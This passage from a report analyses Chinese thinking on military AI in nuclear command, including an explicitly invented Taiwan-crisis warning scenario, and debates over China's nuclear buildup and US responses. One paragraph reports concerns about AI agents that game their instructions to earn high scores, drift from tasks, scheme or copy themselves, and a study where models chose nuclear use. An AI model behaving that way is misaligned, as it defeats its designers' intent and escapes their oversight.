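### Autonomous weapons that act unexpectedly

Competition may lead governments to deploy autonomous weapons before they have tested them properly. Several authors in Bresnick's review fear that a malfunction, or an unexpected response to the enemy, could then cause escalation that neither government wanted. One article warns of "infinite escalation" as autonomous systems respond to each other.

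An unmanned vehicle could most easily cause a nuclear crisis by threatening a nuclear weapon. For example, an American underwater vehicle following a Chinese missile submarine might misjudge a turn and hit it. Beijing would not know whether this was an accident or the start of a campaign to sink its submarines. Saalman noted in 2019 that East Asian states had no clear way to distinguish accidental from intentional collisions, and that this would be most dangerous when one of the vessels carried nuclear weapons.

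### An invented warning during a Taiwan crisis

The following case is invented. On the fifth day of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, a Chinese satellite detects three bright heat sources over the Pacific. They are sunlight reflected from high clouds, but they look like missiles launched from an American submarine. An hour earlier, a cyberattack of unknown origin disabled one of the two radars covering that direction. The other radar would not detect real missiles until they rose above its horizon. If the missiles are real, they will hit a Chinese silo field in 20 minutes, and leaders who want to launch on warning must give the order within 15.

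| Minute | Without AI | With AI that is right | With AI that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The satellite detects the heat. | The satellite detects the heat. | The satellite detects the heat. |
| 2 | Staff begin comparing images and reports by hand. | The system matches the heat to the angle of the sun and rates an attack unlikely. | The system links the heat to the disabled radar and American bomber flights, and rates an attack 94 percent likely. |
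| 5 | Officers disagree about the images. | Officers check the explanation and keep the alert level unchanged. | Officers send the rating to the leadership with a list of possible responses. |
| 9 | Leaders receive an unconfirmed warning. | Leaders receive a report of a probable false alarm. | Leaders order missile crews to prepare, and American satellites detect the activity. |
| 13 | The working radar sees no missiles. | The working radar confirms the false alarm. | The working radar sees no missiles, but officers suspect that hackers have blinded it. |
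| 15 | Leaders decide to wait. | Leaders have no decision to make. | Leaders must choose between the radar and the rating. |

A good system makes this crisis much safer because leaders know by minute 9 that the alarm is probably false. Without AI, they learn this only two minutes before the deadline. A bad system turns three weak pieces of evidence into a single high-confidence figure, which leaders use to dismiss the radar report. It creates a second danger because American commanders see China preparing to launch but don't know why.

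The deadline makes all three versions dangerous. If Chinese leaders were willing to wait for a nuclear explosion before retaliating, they would not launch on a false alarm even if they mistook it for a real attack. Jiang reports that some Chinese experts see no first use as a remedy because it can simplify nuclear command and relieve time pressure. But no first use removes the deadline only if China also waits for the attack to land before retaliating.

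### Chinese arguments for using AI

Chinese authors also argue that AI could make nuclear war less likely. Chen and Zhu thought that better reconnaissance could give rivals who distrust each other more reliable information about each other's actions. They also suggested that AI could help inspectors verify disarmament. Zhang Dongdong of Dalian Maritime University argued in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and arms control agreements easier to enforce.

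Several of the authors Su and Yuan translated also see advantages in using AI for command. AI could compare intelligence from many sources and distinguish real attacks from false ones, as it does in the second version of the invented crisis. It could help communications networks repair themselves after an attack. Some authors hope it will free commanders from fixed habits of thought based on limited experience. This argument is more attractive because the PLA has not fought a major war since 1979.

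The argument for better communications is stronger than the argument for better reconnaissance. A communications network that can repair itself makes Chinese retaliation more certain without threatening anyone else's weapons, whereas reconnaissance reassures one side by revealing where the other's weapons are. An American satellite that shows no Chinese missiles preparing to launch may calm Washington, but Beijing will notice that the United States knows where those missiles are.

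Some Chinese writers also argue that China must not fall behind in military AI. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* examined 59 Chinese articles from 2020 to 2022 and found that defence scholars saw AI as a unique chance to catch up with the United States or overtake it. PLA writers call this "overtaking on a curve", from the idea that a driver can pass a stronger rival on a bend. Many of the defence scholars also worried that the PLA was still behind. Saalman found in 2019 that East Asian experts more generally regarded AI as an equaliser for weaker nuclear states.

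On this view, avoiding military AI would leave China more exposed if American AI could find its missiles and China had no comparable systems to hide or defend them. This reasoning is sound if it rests on an accurate view of American progress. The experts in CSET's first sample often misjudged that progress, and American planners can make the same mistake about China. If each government overestimates the other, both could race to deploy systems that their own experts consider unsafe.

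### Why launch on warning makes AI more attractive

China would need little help from AI to retaliate after a nuclear explosion, because the explosion would confirm the attack and the main problem would be getting orders to the surviving missiles. Launch on warning, by contrast, requires officers to detect the attack, rule out a false alarm, advise the leadership and send orders to the missile units within minutes. Chinese authors cited by China Brief fear that information would overwhelm commanders, and expect AI to screen it and suggest responses.

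China appears to be building the sensors it would need to launch on warning. The Pentagon reported in 2024 that China was developing space and ground-based systems to detect a nuclear launch. China's November 2025 white paper lists early warning and rapid response among the capabilities of its nuclear force. According to a study for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, an American research centre, cited by Saalman, nuclear orders would most likely go directly from the Central Military Commission to the launch units. This would save time but leave fewer officers able to question a mistaken order.

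AI and launch on warning could reinforce each other. Fear that American AI will find Chinese missiles gives China a reason to launch them before they can be destroyed. Launching in time requires faster processing, and AI that provides it makes launch on warning look more practical. The 2024 statement by Xi and Biden on human control would not prevent this, because a person could still make the final decision using information that came almost entirely from machines.

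None of this proves that China has put AI into its nuclear warning system, and Yuan notes that public information on the subject is hard to find. But a move towards launch on warning would be a better sign of growing Chinese reliance on AI than general statements about intelligentised warfare, because it would create a task that people could barely perform unaided.

### Generative AI and agents in command

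Chinese authors writing in 2026 give AI a larger part in command than earlier authors, who mostly discussed systems that recognised targets or sorted data. Generative AI can also write assessments and propose plans. Yuan cites an article on its uses by Deng Xiaolin, Liu Mingkun and Su Junyuan in the first 2026 issue of *Military Digest*. Yuan describes generative AI as a way to produce information for commanders before they ask for it and to keep their picture of the battlefield up to date. In March 2026 Li Teng and colleagues analysed how AI could speed up every step of a military decision, from observation to action.

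Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, wrote in *China Military Science*, a leading PLA journal, that algorithms should create the best plans and that AI should automate decisions in real time, according to an August 2026 report by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. In the same journal, scholars from Zhu's university and the National University of Defense Technology called for people and machines to cooperate more closely in making decisions. Zhu was writing about battlefield command, and the report does not mention nuclear weapons.

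Jiang is more worried about AI agents, which carry out a series of tasks with little supervision. Jiang writes that experts do not really understand how disruptive these agents will be. An agent might exploit a flaw in its instructions to earn a high score without doing what its designers intended, or gradually drift from its original task. Jiang also mentions models that scheme or copy themselves, and cites a King's College London experiment in which AI models often chose to use nuclear weapons. Any of these failures could escalate a conflict if the agent had access to military networks.

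Official publications still insist that commanders stay in charge. On 31 December 2024, the PLA Daily said it preferred a model in which "humans plan and AI executes", as DT Next reported. This is hard to reconcile with Zhu's proposal that algorithms create the plans. For *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026 for keyword combinations. The number of articles stating that human commanders have final authority over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. The number mentioning AI also rose, from 967 to 2,513, so the newspaper became only slightly more likely to include the reminder when it wrote about AI.

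Lim also found about 340 articles connecting AI with the quality of its data. None discussed whether officers frightened by Xi's purges might send false reports that are then fed into military AI. This would affect satellite warnings less, because their data comes from sensors rather than officers. But a system that advised Xi on how many missiles were ready to retaliate would depend on reports from the Rocket Force. If officers exaggerated their readiness, the system could make China's leaders too confident in a crisis.

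### Whether the warnings affect what the PLA buys

Chinese scholars' warnings do not seem to have slowed the PLA's work on military AI. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, covering AI for command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting. According to Lim, the same researchers found that the PLA was developing prototypes for tracking undersea objects and advising commanders. Chinese authors had been warning about several of these uses since at least 2018. CSET has separately analysed 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024.

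A request for proposals shows what a military unit wants, which may differ from what it receives or uses. Contracts for nuclear command and control are among the least likely to appear in public. The procurement records are therefore good evidence that the PLA wants AI for conventional operations that could threaten nuclear forces, but weak evidence about AI in China's own nuclear system.

Some of the warnings may even have encouraged procurement. Chinese experts often cite the gap with the United States as a reason to speed up research. An engineer who warns that American AI could find Chinese submarines is also making a case for Chinese AI to protect them. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology have warned about uncontrollable crises and have also proposed more AI in command, and they may see no contradiction between the two.

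The scholars may influence how the PLA uses AI more than how much AI it buys. Su and Yuan found broad agreement among academics and some PLA officers that AI should only assist with strategic command and that people should make the final decisions. The PLA Daily takes a similar position on command in general. But Bresnick saw no sign in 2024 that Beijing would soon change its guidance on managing military crises, and Xi's instructions in July 2026 called for more military AI. An officer who follows both the PLA Daily's position and Xi's instructions will keep a human commander in charge but give that commander less time to decide.

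## What drives the nuclear buildup

The doubts of China's arms control specialists had little effect on the missile programme, just as scholars' warnings have had little effect on the PLA's purchases of AI. According to Hui Zhang's *China's Nuclear Buildup* (2026), China had about 290 warheads in 2019, most of them on missiles that could not reach the continental United States. It now has about 620. Foreign analysts largely agree on the size of the increase but disagree over whether China is reacting to American weapons, pursuing Xi's political aims or preparing for a war over Taiwan.

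### How large the buildup is

The most detailed public count is *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington. The group identifies bases and launchers in commercial satellite images, checks them against government statements, parades and other researchers' work, and estimates how many warheads each kind of launcher carries. Kristensen and Korda also write the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimate, *World nuclear forces* (2026), which takes account of how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium China has produced. The US Department of Defense's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) gives figures with little supporting evidence, because publishing the evidence could reveal how American intelligence agencies work.

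| Part of the force | Latest estimate | Growth | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads | About 620 (January 2026) | Up from about 600 a year earlier | Kristensen and Korda |
| Warheads | Low 600s (end of 2024) | Up from the low 200s in 2020 | Department of Defense |
| Silos for intercontinental missiles | About 350 new ones, finished or under construction | China previously had 18 | Kristensen and colleagues |
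| Mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles | About 130 | Some brigades have doubled from 6 launchers to 12 | Kristensen and colleagues |
| Mobile launchers for the shorter-range DF-26 | 300, mostly for conventional use | Up from 18 in 2018 | Department of Defense |
| Missile submarines | 6 | Refitted with longer-range missiles | Kristensen and colleagues |
| Early-warning satellites | Probably 5 (early 2025) | 2 added since the start of 2024 | Department of Defense |

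The similar warhead totals in these sources are weaker confirmation of each other than they appear. Kristensen and colleagues could match the American figure of more than 600 only by adding up to 160 warheads for the new silos to the forces they could see. Without those warheads, their count would be about 460. The Department of Defense thinks China has probably loaded more than 100 silos, but commercial satellite images have shown no widespread loading. The department also counts 550 launchers for intercontinental missiles but only 400 missiles, so China is probably still producing missiles for many of those launchers.

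Growth in China's arsenal has recently slowed. The US Department of Defense reports slower warhead production in 2024 but still expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. SIPRI's estimate of the stockpile rose by only 20 warheads during 2025. To reach 1,000 by the end of 2030, China would have to add about 76 a year, nearly four times the 2025 increase.

American projections of China's arsenal have often been wrong. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency expected China to have more than 800 warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it expected more than 460 by 2020, over twice what the Pentagon counted that year. In its 2022 report, the Pentagon projected 1,500 warheads by 2035, but it has not repeated that figure since. Kristensen and colleagues think China has enough nuclear material for about 1,000 warheads but would need to produce more to go far beyond that. Two reactors that China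 describes as civilian could supply plutonium, but they are behind schedule. Zhang considers nuclear material a weaker constraint than many analysts assume.

### Dating the decisions

Chinese leaders have never announced a decision to enlarge the arsenal, so researchers date it from Xi's instructions and from satellite images.

- December 2012: Xi told the missile force to become "powerful", a word that earlier leaders had rarely used about it.
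- December 2015: Xi raised the missile force to a full service, the Rocket Force. In 2016 he told it to "expedite the pace of development".
- March 2020: China began building three silo fields in its northern deserts, with 120, 110 and 90 silos.
- March 2021: Xi told military delegates to "accelerate" the building of strategic deterrent systems.
- 2021: Researchers outside government, including a team at the Federation of American Scientists, revealed the silo fields.
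- October 2022: Xi told the Party Congress that China would develop a "powerful strategic deterrent capability system".

Construction of the silo fields began a year before the order to "accelerate", so the order cannot have prompted it. Zhang concludes that China decided the scale of the new force during Xi's military reforms of 2015–16. Zhao thinks China was already considering important changes by 2014 and that Xi's 2016 visit to the Rocket Force's headquarters was probably a milestone.

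These dates rule out some possible causes. Trump ordered Golden Dome in 2025, too late to explain the silos, though it may affect how many missiles China puts in them. If Zhang is right that the original plan dates from 2015–16, the low-yield warhead the United States announced in 2018 also came too late to explain it.

### Three explanations

Zhang argues that Chinese leaders have always built their nuclear force to counter whichever country they consider their main enemy. In 1965, when they faced both superpowers, they approved four types of missile. The shortest-range missile could hit the Soviet Far East and American bases in South Korea and Taiwan, and the longest-range could reach the continental United States. After border clashes with the Soviet Union in 1969, they redirected the programme against Moscow. In the 1980s, once they could strike back at Soviet cities, they stopped building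 missiles and producing nuclear material.

On this account, Chinese leaders came to see the United States as the main adversary after 2011 and found that their nuclear force was designed for a different enemy. It could barely retaliate against the United States, which was improving its missile defences and the counterforce weapons meant to destroy Chinese missiles before launch. In *Raising the Minimum*, Goldstein (2022) similarly sees the buildup as at least partly a response to missile defence, American nuclear doctrine and worsening relations.

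Hiim, Fravel and Trøan (2023), in *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma*, describe the buildup as a reaction to a different danger, that the United States would use a few nuclear weapons in a war. Chinese strategists came to fear this more because China's conventional forces had grown stronger relative to American forces in the region and the United States was developing lower-yield nuclear weapons. A security dilemma arises when the steps one country takes to protect itself make another less secure. Here, China's conventional strength gives the United States more reason to rely on nuclear weapons, which gives China more reason to build them. Kakihara (2026), reviewing the research, treats this dynamic separately from the pursuit of assured retaliation.

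Zhao accepts that American weapons have influenced Chinese planners but doubts that they are the main cause of the buildup. The political explanation is that Xi wants "strategic counterbalance", enough visible power to make Washington treat China with respect. According to Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted*, Zhao wrote in 2026 that the buildup came largely from a belief that apparent Chinese weakness was inviting American assertiveness. The motive is partly defensive, and Zhao calls insecurity and ambition "two sides of the same coin".

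Many American officials and analysts think China is preparing to coerce its rivals or fight over Taiwan. The Department of Defense believes Beijing probably wants its nuclear weapons to play a growing role in deterring or limiting outside involvement in a conventional war. The Center for Global Security Research expects a stronger nuclear force to give China more freedom to act in a Taiwan Strait conflict. If American leaders feared that helping Taiwan could end in a nuclear exchange, they might stay out or limit their help.

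Some Americans go further. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) quotes an air force general, who called the expansion part of "a broader project to reshape the Indo-Pacific", and Trump, who predicted in 2025 that China would be equal in nuclear weapons within five years. Kristensen and colleagues see no evidence that China will reach parity. Even 1,500 warheads would be less than half the current American stockpile.

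### Timing

Zhao objects to the reactive explanation partly because of the pace of the buildup. American improvements were mostly gradual and predictable, yet China began building three silo fields at about the same time, after decades of introducing new weapons step by step. Supporters of the explanation can reply that gradual changes may have a sudden effect on a small force, because missile defences could stop the few warheads that survived a first strike. This explains why China might have needed more warheads, but it is less convincing as a reason for building so many silos at once.

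The political explanation fits the pace of the buildup better than Zhang's account does, but timing is only weak evidence for choosing between them. Xi asked for a stronger missile force soon after taking power, before relations with Washington had badly deteriorated, and his language became more urgent as they worsened. Zhang's account fits nearly the same dates because it starts from Beijing's decision to treat the United States as its main adversary.

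Xi has also told the PLA to be militarily prepared by 2027, which supports the Taiwan explanation because it gives planners a reason to hurry. But all three silo fields were still under construction in 2026, and Kristensen and colleagues think they may be years from full operation. Supporters of the Taiwan explanation can answer that a partly finished force might still make Washington hesitate, and that the 2027 deadline for readiness doesn't set a date for war.

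### The choice of silos

Zhao argues that silos are a poor way to counter missile defence. China could get past interceptors more cheaply with better decoys, manoeuvring missiles or launches from directions American radars cover poorly. Russia has the same worry and developed unusual delivery systems instead, but it already had a large arsenal and a treaty limited its expansion.

The best reply is that China has done both. In July 2021 it tested its fractional orbital bombardment system. The weapon flew about 40,000 kilometres around the world, then glided towards its target and narrowly missed.

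Silos also protect China's missiles against a first strike. They stand about three kilometres apart, and Kristensen and colleagues write that the fields are beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles. China can make an attack even harder by leaving some silos empty. If it put 100 missiles in 320 silos, for example, an attacker aiming two warheads at each target would need 200 warheads if it knew which silos were full, but 640 if it did not.

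The Department of Defense thinks China very likely intends the loaded silos for launch on warning, which would require launching missiles in quick succession. The PLA did this in December 2024, when it launched several intercontinental missiles from a training centre. A silo's fixed position matters less if its missile can leave before an incoming strike hits. These military uses considerably weaken Zhao's objection.

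Zhao sees quick, visible construction as the political attraction of silos. But American intelligence agencies reportedly found silo lids that did not work properly, and Zhao thinks such faults may reflect pressure to build too fast as well as corruption. In spring 2024, satellites photographed covers over more than 30 silos at one field, probably during repairs. The repairs suggest that China wants the silos to work and not only to be seen, although faults the Americans already knew about would also have made the silos less impressive as a display.

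The Taiwan explanation accounts less well for the silos because, as Zhao points out, intercontinental missiles have no direct role in managing nuclear escalation in a regional war. They could still help indirectly by deterring American attacks on the Chinese mainland while other forces fought over Taiwan.

The DF-26, the most likely carrier of a low-yield warhead, fits the Taiwan war explanation much better. It can reach American bases in Guam, and the Department of Defense thinks China is probably pursuing nuclear weapons with yields below 10 kilotons, less than that of the Hiroshima bomb. Yet Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the DF-26 accounts for only about 100 of China's 620 warheads. Preparation for a Taiwan war may therefore explain an important part of the buildup without explaining most of the new warheads.

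### Surprised experts and official denials

Shortly before foreign researchers revealed the silos, senior Chinese experts, including military ones, were arguing that China's deterrent was still largely credible. Zhao takes their surprise at the silos as evidence that military needs did not drive the buildup. But the government had excluded many of them from its secret planning, so their surprise is weak evidence of the buildup's purpose. Their view that the deterrent needed only modest improvements carries more weight, because they followed American weapons closely.

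Zhang and Zhao disagree most clearly about what drives the buildup. Zhang argues that Chinese leaders kept their old standard, a reliable ability to strike back, and concluded that the existing force no longer met it. But Wu Riqiang's modelling suggests that earlier leaders had accepted retaliation that was far from assured. If Wu is right, Xi wanted more certainty than his predecessors did, though the threat may also have grown. This higher standard could reflect political ambition or a greater fear of war with the United States.

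The experts' surprise fits the political and Taiwan explanations more easily, but it does not help to choose between them, because Xi could have bypassed the specialists and ordered the buildup either to gain status or to prepare for war.

Zhao also asks why Beijing did not blame American weapons for its buildup and press Washington to limit them. Officials instead denied a significant expansion and said they were modernising the arsenal for "reliability and safety reasons". Beijing could have had good reasons to deny the buildup even if it was reacting to American weapons. Admitting the buildup would have invited demands for arms control and contradicted China's claim to keep only a minimum force. It would also have implied that the old deterrent no longer worked, which would have been dangerous to reveal before the new silos were ready.

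The denials are equally hard to reconcile with the other explanations. If Xi wanted to impress or frighten the United States, he had reason to advertise the buildup. Zhao answers that Beijing relied on American satellites to reveal it. That is plausible, but it means analysts could read either an announcement or a denial as evidence of a political purpose.

### The missing buildups of 1983 and 2002

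In 1983 President Ronald Reagan's administration launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to build defences against ballistic missiles. In 2002 the George W. Bush administration withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences. China did not greatly enlarge its arsenal after either decision, although the reactive explanation seems to imply that it would.

Zhang makes a good case that China had little reason to race against an American missile shield in 1983, because it was building its nuclear force against the Soviet Union and regarded the United States as a quasi-ally.

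It is harder to explain the buildup as a reaction to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Zhang says that Beijing came to see the United States as its main adversary only after 2011, but Chinese specialists were worried about American missile defences well before then. Defenders of this explanation can add that the first American interceptors were few and that new missiles take years to develop. Zhao allows that China may have conceived some of its programmes in response to the withdrawal, but this would not explain why it started three silo fields at once almost twenty years later.

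Zhang's reply also partly supports Zhao's argument. If Chinese leaders could accept an American shield while the United States was friendly but not once it became hostile, their political judgement determined which weapons they treated as threats. Zhang and Zhao would then disagree mainly about whether the leaders wanted the new missiles only for reliable retaliation, as Zhang thinks, or also to change American behaviour, as Zhao thinks.

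The political explanation accounts more easily for the lack of growth in 1983 and 2002, because the leaders of the time still held the missile force back. But an explanation based on one leader's outlook can fit almost any date. The Taiwan explanation can also account for the lack of growth, since China's conventional forces were probably too weak in both years to take the island even if nuclear threats kept the United States away.

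None of the three explanations covers the whole buildup. Kristensen and colleagues attribute the silos to several motives, including protecting against a first strike, overcoming missile defence, gaining prestige, and responding to improvements in Russian and Indian as well as American forces. Zhao also thinks different weapons serve different purposes. The evidence best fits a political decision that the United States had become the main danger, followed by military planning that gave the new force practical uses. Xi's wish to look strong probably explains the speed of the buildup better than American weapons do.

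### What American restraint could achieve

Zhang concludes that the extent of the buildup will depend heavily on which missile defences and counterforce weapons the United States builds. If so, a limit on interceptors might persuade China to leave many silos empty. Kristensen and colleagues calculate that putting a single-warhead missile in every new desert silo would raise the warheads on China's intercontinental missiles from just over 400 to about 600, so American restraint could affect roughly 200 warheads even if China built no more silos.

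If Xi's purpose is political, American restraint might achieve much less. He could decide that the buildup was working and continue it, or suspect that Washington was only waiting for a better moment. If China is mainly preparing for war over Taiwan, limits on homeland missile defence would probably matter less than American plans for nuclear use in Asia and the state of the Taiwan dispute.

American expansion, by contrast, would probably encourage the buildup under all three explanations. It could make Chinese retaliation less certain, persuade Xi that China still looked too weak, or give PLA planners new American options to counter. In Zhao's account of regional weapons, Washington might see China's ability to fight a limited nuclear war as preparation for first use and improve its ability to destroy the remaining Chinese weapons. China would then fear a first strike and build more. The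 United States may still need some new weapons to deter China, but it can probably speed up the buildup more easily than slow it.

Even if the buildup is politically driven, it may be open to influence. Zhao thinks Chinese leaders are probably deciding step by step, reviewing their security before each new commitment. In that case, military restraint would have a better chance if the wider relationship also improved, which Chinese officials say they want first.

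It would be hard to tell whether American restraint was slowing China's buildup. Chinese warhead production slowed in 2024 even though Washington had not agreed to limit its missile defences. The purges, faulty equipment or production problems may have caused the slowdown. If production slowed again after an American concession, analysts could easily give the concession too much credit. The number of silos China fills over several years and the number of warheads it puts on each missile would be better evidence.

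## Whether a larger arsenal makes Washington more cautious

American restraint might do little to slow China's nuclear buildup, but Chinese leaders are counting on the buildup to restrain the United States. They expect a larger arsenal to make American leaders both more careful about fighting China and more accommodating about trade, technology and human rights. These two claims need different evidence, because an American president could decide that a war over Taiwan was too dangerous and still ban the sale of advanced chips to China.

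Zhao takes seriously the claim that a larger Chinese arsenal makes Washington more cautious militarily, though Western experts disagree about how much a large arsenal adds to what a small one already achieves. He is more doubtful that more warheads would produce political accommodation. Senior Chinese officials never explain how they would, and Chinese experts do not examine the idea thoroughly. Zhao's article *The Real Motives for China's Nuclear Expansion* calls it an "untested belief". American experts are often puzzled about how it could work even in theory.

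Zhao draws a comparison with the Cold War. Nuclear weapons helped keep the United States and the Soviet Union from fighting each other directly, but they did not prevent proxy wars, political confrontation or economic sanctions. Over time these pressures strained the Soviet system and hastened its collapse. This precedent is discouraging for Beijing because these are the kinds of pressure that Xi most fears.

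A defender of the Chinese view could point to the early 1970s, when Moscow had roughly caught up in nuclear weapons and Washington agreed to arms limits and more trade. But after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, President Jimmy Carter restricted grain sales to it, even though it was better armed than it had been in the early 1970s.

### Studies of nuclear superiority

The theory of brinkmanship explains how the size of an arsenal could affect a crisis. Neither government would choose nuclear war, but each can let a crisis continue and accept some risk of losing control. The government willing to accept more risk should prevail. In the simplest version, a government stands firm as long as the chance of nuclear war is lower than the value of what it is defending divided by the damage it would suffer in the war.

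The table below uses invented numbers. The dispute is worth 2 to the United States and 10 to China, which is closer to it. China would lose 100 in a nuclear war.

| China's nuclear force | Cost of nuclear war to the United States | Highest risk the United States accepts | Highest risk China accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and vulnerable | 10 | 20% | 10% |
| Larger and secure | 50 | 4% | 10% |
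| Twice as destructive again | 100 | 2% | 10% |

In the calculation, the United States outlasts China when the Chinese force is small but gives in first once that force is secure. This supports the claim that a larger arsenal makes Washington more cautious militarily, but most of the benefit comes from making a vulnerable force secure. Doubling the damage again lowers the American limit by only two percentage points, in a crisis that China would already have won. China gains no leverage over chip exports, because they carry almost no risk of nuclear war however many missiles China has.

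Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, tested a version of this theory in a 2013 article, *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*. He examined 20 crises between nuclear-armed states from 1945 to 2001, including the Chinese-Soviet border clashes of 1969 and the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96. He paired each state with each of its opponents, which produced 52 cases. States with more nuclear weapons than their opponents were more likely to achieve their goals, even after he allowed for differences in conventional strength.

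Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reached a different conclusion that year in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*. They studied more than 200 cases from 1918 to 2001 in which a state threatened force to make another change its behaviour. Threats from nuclear-armed states were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states, even when the nuclear-armed states had nuclear superiority. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that threats work best if the state making them could seize what it wants or carry out the threat with little harm to itself. Nuclear weapons are poorly suited to conquering territory, and using them would severely harm the user too.

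The studies disagree partly because they count different things. In Kroenig's data, a state could win a crisis by keeping what it already had. Sechser and Fuhrmann counted only demands for change, many of them against countries without nuclear weapons. Nuclear superiority could therefore help a state resist pressure without helping it extract concessions.

Kroenig's sample is also small, and several of its 52 cases come from the same crisis. The United States took part in many of them, and its nuclear superiority is hard to separate from its other advantages. The Cuban missile crisis is the most famous American success, yet Ruiz and Preble argue in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter* (2026) that the American leader whose judgement mattered most ended it convinced that superiority was useless.

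Even with the 1,000 warheads the Pentagon expects by 2030, China would still have far fewer than the United States. On Kroenig's result, the buildup would therefore help China only if the size of the gap matters, and not just which side has more. Sechser and Fuhrmann's findings suggest that a larger arsenal would do little to make Washington end arms sales to Taiwan or lift export controls, since both would require the United States to change what it is doing. Their findings are more consistent with a larger arsenal helping China deter American intervention in a war.

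Xi reportedly hopes that visible strength will change American policy without explicit threats or crises. The studies are a poor test of this part of the leadership's theory, because if a government became more accommodating before anyone threatened it, the change would not appear in either set of cases.

### What Washington has done since 2021

After researchers revealed China's silo fields in 2021, the Biden administration avoided a nuclear buildup. Its 2022 review of nuclear policy emphasised being able to move nuclear weapons to the Indo-Pacific region. In June 2023 the administration still publicly opposed enlarging the US arsenal, and it left its successor to decide whether to deploy more strategic warheads. But it did not become more accommodating about technology, and in October 2022 it imposed sweeping controls on sales of advanced chips to China.

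A workshop summary from the Center for Global Security Research (2026) concluded in January that the United States had still not adapted its strategic forces to China's "strategic breakout". According to the summary, this relaxed approach could only reinforce the belief in Beijing and Moscow that the United States was in decline. Chinese leaders could take American inaction as a sign that their larger arsenal was making Washington more cautious, even if Washington was just slow to respond.

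American officials have noticed China's buildup. They had long treated China as a "lesser-included" threat, meaning that a force designed to deter Russia would also be enough to deter China. An article in Lawfare describes a new debate over whether deterring both countries at once requires a larger arsenal. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026, which removed a legal obstacle to expanding the American arsenal.

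In March 2026 testimony included in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Documentation* (2026), Robert Kadlec, the assistant secretary responsible for nuclear deterrence, told Congress that facing two nuclear peers was "the central, organizing challenge" for American defence strategy. Kadlec did not think the United States had to match the combined Chinese and Russian arsenals, but he called for a nuclear-armed cruise missile that ships or submarines could carry near China. He also argued that Golden Dome would demonstrate that "coercion will fail". China's growing strength impressed American officials, as Chinese leaders intended, but one conclusion those officials drew was that the United States had to become harder to coerce.

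The strongest evidence of military caution comes from a 2026 speech at the National War College by Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief (*Remarks by Under Secretary of War for Policy Elbridge Colby*). Colby told officers that they could no longer plan for total victory over a major nuclear power. He acknowledged that "escalation dominance", the ability to prevail at every level of violence, was not realistically attainable at a credible cost. He also warned that an opponent fighting close to home might care more about the outcome than Americans did.

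But Colby drew a different conclusion from the one Beijing wants. He told the officers that this was not an argument for passivity, and he favors "denial defense", which means stopping an attacker from seizing and holding an ally's or partner's key territory. If Chinese troops failed to take Taiwan, for example, Beijing would have to choose between accepting failure and escalating. Colby wants to put the burden of that choice on the opponent and accepts that this may require large-scale force.

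### Limited nuclear options

In August 2026 Colby described a review of American nuclear strategy to a conference in Omaha. *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) reports that he wanted "rationally employable, limited options" that would not lead to an uncontrollable spiral. These probably include more tactical nuclear weapons. The argument for them is the same as the one for smaller Chinese warheads, that a leader whose only other choice is to destroy cities may do nothing.

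NBC News reported that the review would put less emphasis on damage limitation. Colby did not say so directly, but told the conference that because both countries had nuclear weapons, "nobody's going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate". Liang thinks this came close to acknowledging mutual vulnerability with China, which American governments have always refused to do.

China's new silos give the Pentagon a practical reason to change its plans. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) estimates that the United States has about 1,800 warheads available for prompt use. Aiming two at every silo in China's northern deserts would take more than a third of them, before planners assigned any to Russia.

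Ankit Panda, a nuclear expert at the Carnegie Endowment, told Breaking Defense (*Pentagon wants 'expanding options' for nuclear weapons, officials say*, 2026) that the United States would not necessarily stop trying to limit damage from either country. He thought it was postponing the problem of limiting damage from both at once.

An American shift to tactical weapons could also leave China less secure in a regional war. Admiral Richard Correll, who commands American strategic forces, argued that a greater variety of weapons would make adversaries less likely to consider using nuclear weapons regionally. But Washington has kept the option to use nuclear weapons first in extreme circumstances, and Chinese strategists already fear that it would use a few if it were losing a war over Taiwan. If China's silos persuade Washington to rely less on a large strategic strike and more on small regional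 ones, China will face a greater risk of limited nuclear attack even as the risk of a large one falls.

China's conventional forces may explain this shift better than its warheads do. The Arms Control Association (2026) recounts in its August newsletter that Colby predicted in 2014 that Washington might turn to nuclear weapons to compensate for conventional inferiority. In 2022, well before the present review, he recommended limited nuclear use against targets the Chinese government values.

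Many in Congress want more strategic and tactical nuclear weapons. Congress has paid to reopen missile tubes on American submarines and has ordered the Pentagon to plan for putting more warheads on land-based missiles. A draft defence bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee recommends new tactical weapons for launch from aircraft and from the ground. Supporters of a larger strategic force argue that an enemy will not believe a threat to use tactical weapons unless the United States would also win a bigger exchange. An unnamed congressional staff member told NBC that it was hard to imagine a study more at odds with Trump's stated wish to make the nuclear deterrent "great again".

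Golden Dome, the planned US missile defense system, has less secure support. The administration requested $17.5 billion for it in the 2027 fiscal year, but most of the money depended on a separate spending bill that Congress might not pass. If Congress rejected the bill, Chinese observers might credit China's missiles for a decision that owed more to the system's cost and Republican divisions over spending.

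### What Chinese writers see in Ukraine

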